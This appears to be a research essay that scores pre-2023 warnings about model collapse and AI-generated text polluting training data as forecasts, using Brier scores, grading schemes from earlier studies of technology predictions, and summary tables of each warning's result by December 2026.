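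There is no clear case of a leading model getting worse after being trained on web text that included earlier models' output. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), Dolezal and colleagues (2026) and Visokay and colleagues (2026) discuss such damage as something that might happen to future models, and none names a released model that has suffered it. Language models became far better at programming, mathematics and most other tasks between 2022 and late 2026, while the amount of generated text on the web grew quickly.

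This rules out a general breakdown so far, but not a smaller harm from generated text. Developers were also using more computing power, more data and better methods, which could hide such harm. Training two models on the same crawl, with and without its generated text, would isolate the harm, but that requires finding the generated text, and the best free detector that Visokay and colleagues tested missed more than a quarter of machine-written English.

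Loss of variety is harder to rule out, because a model can improve on most tests while its writing becomes more uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues considered this a more pressing problem than total collapse. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages resemble one another, which shows that what people publish with these models is already less varied. The next crawl therefore contains more text of the same kind. The finding does not show that the models became less varied by learning from one another, since developers also tune them towards a particular style.

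Small languages are probably the most exposed. Developers who want clean training text can fall back on an enormous amount of older human writing in English, but very little in Greenlandic. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that model collapse most threatens communities that speak such languages, while acknowledging that researchers still disagree about its extent and that some chains of models stabilise. It also suggests, based on iterated learning, that passing data through several generations could remove some false information. But when a language has few readers to notice mistakes, there is little reason to expect that the information lost would be the false information.

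## Scoring the warnings as forecasts

Most people who warned about polluted training data before 2023 did not say how much harm they expected, how likely it was or when it would come. This makes it hard to judge who was right, even with measurements of the web. Researchers who graded older predictions about technology had the same problem and found several ways to deal with it.

### How others have graded old predictions

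*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) examines how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts. He learned little, partly because so many old forecasts were vague. Anyone can check a 1980 prediction that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, but a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988 left unclear how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Muehlhauser allows that a grader can still score a vague prediction if every reasonable reading gives the same result.

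Even a definite forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at 232 million, but the graders found two sources that disagreed, one of which started counting at 15. If someone had forecast in 2022 that a fifth of English web pages would contain machine-written text by 2026, graders would face the same problem. In summer 2026, Bestvater and colleagues put the share at 10% and Visokay and colleagues put it at 33%, though both used the same archive and free detector.

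Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are. A person who is right half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50% sure, but was overconfident if they claimed 90%. Graders usually lack a baseline, such as a forecast that extends the existing trend, so they cannot tell a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) were more lenient, counting any falsifiable statement about the future of AI as a prediction, even without a date. They treated conditional statements as narrower predictions. If an argument was not falsifiable as written, they looked for the most reasonable version that was, without exaggerating opponents' claims or weakening those of allies. For example, John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth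 of a certain sentence about itself. They reduced this to the claim that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI. The reduced version of an argument usually rules out less than the original seemed to, and the original's author may not accept it.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined a paper by Stephen Omohundro on dangerous behaviour to expect from general AI systems. They judged it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen, so a text's score can depend on whether it is assessed as a warning or as a forecast.

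Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how, in 2022, Arb Research graded several hundred predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Arb used a third verdict, "ambiguous", for unclear cases and near misses. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to score the writers' confidence, because he mainly wanted to know whether they had made non-obvious predictions that came true.

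| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if ambiguous cases count as wrong | Hit rate on difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky left ambiguous cases out of his hit rates, which favors writers who are often vague. The difficulty of the predictions matters more. Heinlein's overall hit rate is only somewhat worse than the others', but he got just one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

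### A dated forecast about running out of text

At least one 2022 paper on training data did give numbers and dates. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast when developers would use up the supply of high-quality text, meaning books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and higher-quality web pages.

1. Project the largest training set. In October 2022 it held about 2 trillion words, and the size had been doubling roughly every 16 months.
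2. Estimate the supply. They put it at 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion, and assumed that it would grow by 4% to 5% a year.
3. Find the date when the training set becomes as large as the supply.

Their median date was the middle of 2024, and their 90% interval ran from mid-2023 to autumn 2025. A rough check points to 2025, which is later than their median but inside the interval. The supply was 4.5 times the largest training set, so training sets would need a little over two doublings, or just under three years, to reach it.

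The paper's abstract gives the date as "likely before 2026", while the main text gives it as "almost surely" before 2027 if current trends continue. Although these dates aren't entirely consistent, the forecast includes a quantity, a date, a condition and a probability.

Two years later, the same six researchers revised the forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They moved the median to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032, for two reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than collections of books and papers, which multiplied the estimated supply by five. Developers had also found that they could train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

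Training sets grew faster than the trend. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or about 12 trillion words by the researchers' rule of thumb. That was more than their central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. The researchers correctly predicted that training sets would soon reach that size, but the text did not then run out as they had expected.

The Brier score, a common way to grade a probability, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 2022 interval implies a 95% chance of exhaustion by autumn 2025. If exhaustion did not happen by then, the score is 0.95², or about 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

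According to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, however, Elon Musk told a livestream that developers had already used up essentially all human knowledge, "basically last year". He gave no count and did not define what he was counting. Outsiders cannot check the claim because some of the largest developers do not publish the size of their training sets. The researchers' own revision is better evidence, and by that standard the 2022 forecast was wrong. It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast.

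Forecasts also change when others repeat them. Prospect's *What happens when AI trains itself?* (2023) correctly quoted the line about 2027, but also said that companies would run out "as soon as 2026". The paper's interval had ended in 2025, so the shortage would probably have arrived by 2026, but the magazine presented that year as the earliest date for it.

The 2022 paper mentions generated text mainly as something that might make the supply of training data almost unlimited, if it proved useful. It does not warn about data feedback loops, but it shows how detailed a forecast could have been at the time.

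### Three scorings in full

Ghorbani and colleagues gave a typical vague warning in 2021 when they wrote that machine-generated text on the web might lower the quality of future models. Their warning was about training data and they named a mechanism, but they didn't specify a share of generated text, a measure of quality or a date. "Might" could also stand for almost any probability. If no harm ever came, someone who had meant 5% would have a Brier score of 0.0025, while someone who had meant 50% would have a score of 0.25.

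The warning is too vague to score, because at least two reasonable, testable versions of it give different results. The first is that by the end of 2026 a leading developer will have released a model that is worse than its predecessor because of generated text from the web. Nobody has reported such a model, so this version looks false. The second is that some leading model will be slightly worse than it would have been without that text. This may well be true, but nobody has trained a leading model both with and without that text to find out.

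Taori and Hashimoto's theorem of September 2022 is a conditional prediction with a bound. If the model labels a share λ of the new data, its bias can end up at most δ/(1 − λ) from the human figure, where δ is how far a model strays from its own training data. The bias is measurable. The prediction needs no date, and because it is a theorem, it needs no probability either.

The theorem is sound, but using it in practice requires an estimate of δ, which can be wrong. When Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from their first language model, the estimate failed in one experiment, where beam search produced more quotation marks than the formula allowed. The estimate held in their experiment with pictures of dogs.

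By the middle of 2025, about 35% of new websites contained AI-written or AI-assisted text, a measurement that gives a value for λ nobody had in 2022. With λ at 0.35, the limit is about 1.5δ, so a model that would be two points off the human figure on its own could end up about three points off. This is a rough use of the theorem, which covers labels on human-made inputs and a single model. But a reader who trusted the theorem in 2022 and guessed the share correctly would have expected a mild effect by now unless δ was large.

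In December 2022, Heikkilä quoted Mike Cook as saying that AI pictures from 2022 would be in "any model that is made from now on". Cook was talking about training data, and he named a mechanism. His forecast is yes-or-no, since the pictures are either present or not. It covers every model made after he spoke, and his wording implies certainty.

The claim is very probably true if it is read fairly, as being about models trained on a fresh scrape of the web. It was also easy to predict, because LAION-5B already contained pictures from older generators, so it would rate about 2 or 3 on Arb's scale. Taken literally, the claim was false within about three months, but that refutation is pedantic. It rests on a March 2023 report by Martínez and colleagues, who trained a small image generator on only about a thousand photographs of flowers. The claim does not mention harm, so it earns no credit for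 predicting it.

### The web will fill, and models will get worse

Many warnings combine a claim about the web with a claim about later models. A warning scored as a single statement fails if either claim fails. Scoring the claims separately is more informative because they have fared differently so far.

The prediction that AI text would fill the web has been fairly accurate, though its accuracy depends on whether "fill" means, say, a tenth of English pages or half of them. It also depends on the type of site. According to Pew Research Center, signs of AI authorship were about equally common on .com, .org, .edu and .gov pages when ChatGPT came out. They have since increased mainly on .com and .org pages, so someone who read only government and university sites would have noticed little change.

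The claim about models has done badly in its strong form. In weaker forms, such as a loss of variety, it is unresolved.

Splitting has the drawback of giving half a point to anyone who attached an uncertain prediction to a safe one. Machine-made text on the web was already increasing by 2021, so correctly predicting more of it deserves less credit than correctly predicting its effect.

The table applies the six tests to the main statements. "Too vague" means that reasonable readings give different results.

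| Source and date | Claim and mechanism | About training data? | Conditions | Measurable quantity | Date | Probability | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venugopal and colleagues, July 2011 | A program that learns from its own translations reinforces its errors | Yes | No filtering | Errors, but no amount | None | None | Plausible; no published test on Google's data |
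| Wiggins, 2011 | Bad patterns gain weight, and translations could get worse | Yes | None | None | None | "Could" | Too vague |
| Norvig, February 2014 | Machine translations on the web could become a bigger problem | Yes | None | None | None | "Could" | Too vague |
| Simard, 2014 | Machine translations help only a system that is worse than their source | Yes | Texts from the same field | BLEU | Not needed | None | Supported in his own tests |
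| OpenAI, November 2019 | Text from larger models will be harder to detect | No | None | Detector accuracy | None | None | Probably right, but not about this subject |
| Bender and colleagues, March 2021 | Stereotypes in a model's output reach the next model | Yes | None | Stereotypes, but no amount | None | None | Similar effects in experiments; not measured on the web |
| Dodge and colleagues, 2021 | Web crawls will contain more machine-made text | Yes | People use text generators more | Share of a crawl | None | "Will" | Right |
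| Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021 | Machine-made text might lower the quality of later models | Yes | None | None | None | "Might" | Too vague |
| Gwern, May 2022, on the web | Generated material will spread slowly | Yes | None | Share of the web | None | None | Wrong |
| Gwern, May 2022, on models | Pollution cannot push image quality below what old data supports | Yes | Developers keep old data | Image quality, but no measure | None | None, but stated flatly | Right so far |
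| LessWrong newcomer, 2022 | Models learn to imitate older models, and progress slows | Yes | AI advances slowly enough for the web to fill first | Rate of progress, but no measure | None | None | Condition not met |
| Taori and Hashimoto, September 2022 | Bias grows, but only up to a limit | Yes | Share of human data; steady error | Distance from the human figure | Not needed | Not needed | Proved; one practical estimate failed |
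| Hataya and colleagues, November 2022 | Generated pictures make trained models less accurate or less varied | Yes | Generated shares of 20%, 40% and 80%, for one generation | Accuracy and recall | Not needed | None | Later experiments also found a lack of variety |
| LessWrong commenter, November 2022 or later | Models stay fixed on the styles of 2010–2030 | Yes | None | None | About 2030 | None | Too early |
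| Cook, December 2022 | AI pictures from 2022 will be in every later model | Yes | None | Presence of such pictures | From then on | Implied certainty | Literally wrong; fair version very probably right |
| Ippolito, December 2022 | Data free of AI output will be harder to find | Yes | None | None | None | None | Very probably right |
| Villalobos and colleagues, October 2022, for comparison | Training sets outgrow the supply of good text | Yes, but not contamination | Current trends continue | Words | Before 2027 | "Almost surely" | Wrong about the supply |

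### The forecast that nothing would choke

Gwern's essay should also be scored as a forecast, like the warnings it answered. In 2023 Ross Anderson, who helped write the first paper on model collapse, compared models trained on their own output to engines "choking on their own exhaust", according to Prospect. Gwern had argued a year earlier that developers would avoid this problem.

He gave no date or probability either. But he flatly claimed that it could not happen, so one clear case of a leading image model ruined by generated pictures, in any year, would have counted against him. None had appeared after four and a half years. A claim that something may happen can almost never be refuted, so his claim deserves more credit than an undated warning would have earned if the harm had appeared.

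Gwern deserves limited credit, because image models had been improving quickly before he wrote. Anyone who extended that trend would have done as well. Muehlhauser found that most old forecasts lacked this kind of baseline. Gwern was also wrong that generated material would spread slowly, although his argument about old data did not depend on that. His claim about quality does not cover pictures that are individually good but too alike.

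### If dates and probabilities are not required

The ranking depends heavily on which tests a statement has to pass.

| What a statement must include | Statements that qualify | Best record among them |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity, date and explicit probability | Villalobos and colleagues | None, since the forecast missed |
| Quantity and date | Also Cook | None, since both are wrong as written |
| Quantity, with no date required | Also Taori and Hashimoto, Hataya and colleagues, Simard, and Dodge and colleagues | Taori and Hashimoto |
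| Mechanism and direction only | Nearly all | Dodge and colleagues on the web, Gwern on models |

Only two statements can be scored under the strictest rules, and both were wrong as written. Two cases are far too few to show that definite forecasters are worse than vague ones, but they do show how vagueness protects a forecaster from being proved wrong. If Cook had said "many models", he would probably have been right, but readers would have learned little from his forecast.

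If the date is ignored, the experimenters move to the top. Taori and Hashimoto rank highest because their result covers both a mild and a severe outcome, and they state what separates the two. Hataya and colleagues' figures were useful in a similar way, since they implied that a classifier would lose only about a point of accuracy if a fifth of its training pictures were generated. Dodge and colleagues rank lower because even a very small rise would have made them right, but they made the best prediction about the web itself.

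If a warning only has to get the mechanism and direction right, Venugopal and colleagues score best, because they described the loop more than ten years before it got its present name and measured part of it. But this rule hardly distinguishes between the warnings, since tentative ones like Norvig's "could" and Ghorbani and colleagues' "might" pass as easily as a theorem does.

### Selection, prevention and hindsight

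Anyone looking for forerunners of model collapse starts from what happened in 2023 and works backwards, so they find people who mentioned the problem and miss those who worried about something else. If 200 people had each made a vague guess in 2019 about what would go wrong with language models, and each guess had a 5% chance of looking right by now, about ten of them would seem to have had foresight.

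Karnofsky reduced this problem by choosing writers who were famous for their fiction and having Arb grade all the predictions it could find in about a third of their non-fiction. Nobody has done the same for polluted training data, but one test of this kind is possible. OpenAI's long 2019 report on the social effects of GPT-2 described the dangers OpenAI foresaw, but did not mention that later models might learn from GPT-2's output. The forecast that good text would run out is another useful check, because it was a rival worry about training data from the same period and turned out to be wrong.

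Restricting the search to well-qualified people would not solve the problem. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where leading scientists launched AI as a field, with the criticism of AI by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and an outsider. Dreyfus turned out to be right, although by every reasonable measure the scientists should have been more reliable. A grader who excludes forum comments because of who wrote them may exclude some of the best predictions, along with a great many bad ones.

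A warning may also prevent the harm it describes, if developers respond by filtering their data, as OpenAI's Whisper team did. Defending a failed warning this way requires evidence that developers acted on it and that their models would otherwise have been worse. Without that evidence, the same defence could be made for any failed warning. For Whisper, there is good evidence that the developers acted on the warning, but only indirect evidence that the model would have been worse, from Ngo and colleagues' later tests of similar filters. In translation, Simard's test of a perfect filter suggests that there was usually little harm to prevent when contamination was below 20%. Successful filtering also supports Gwern's view, since he had expected developers to solve the problem with engineering.

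A modern reader knows that models trained on model output can lose rare cases and variety, and can easily read those effects into an old warning. Bender and colleagues were writing about stereotypes and abuse when they remarked that future models may ingest the output of earlier ones, but the remark now reads like a description of model collapse. Gwern's essay is easy to misread in the same way because of its present title, which he added later.

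Writing down the weakest and strongest reasonable readings of each forecast before looking at the results is a partial safeguard. Dodge and colleagues' forecast holds under both readings, because the share of machine-made text has risen by every measure researchers have tried. Gwern should get credit only for the narrower claim that image quality would not fall, because the stronger reading, that generated pictures do no harm of any kind, conflicts with Hataya and colleagues' experiments.
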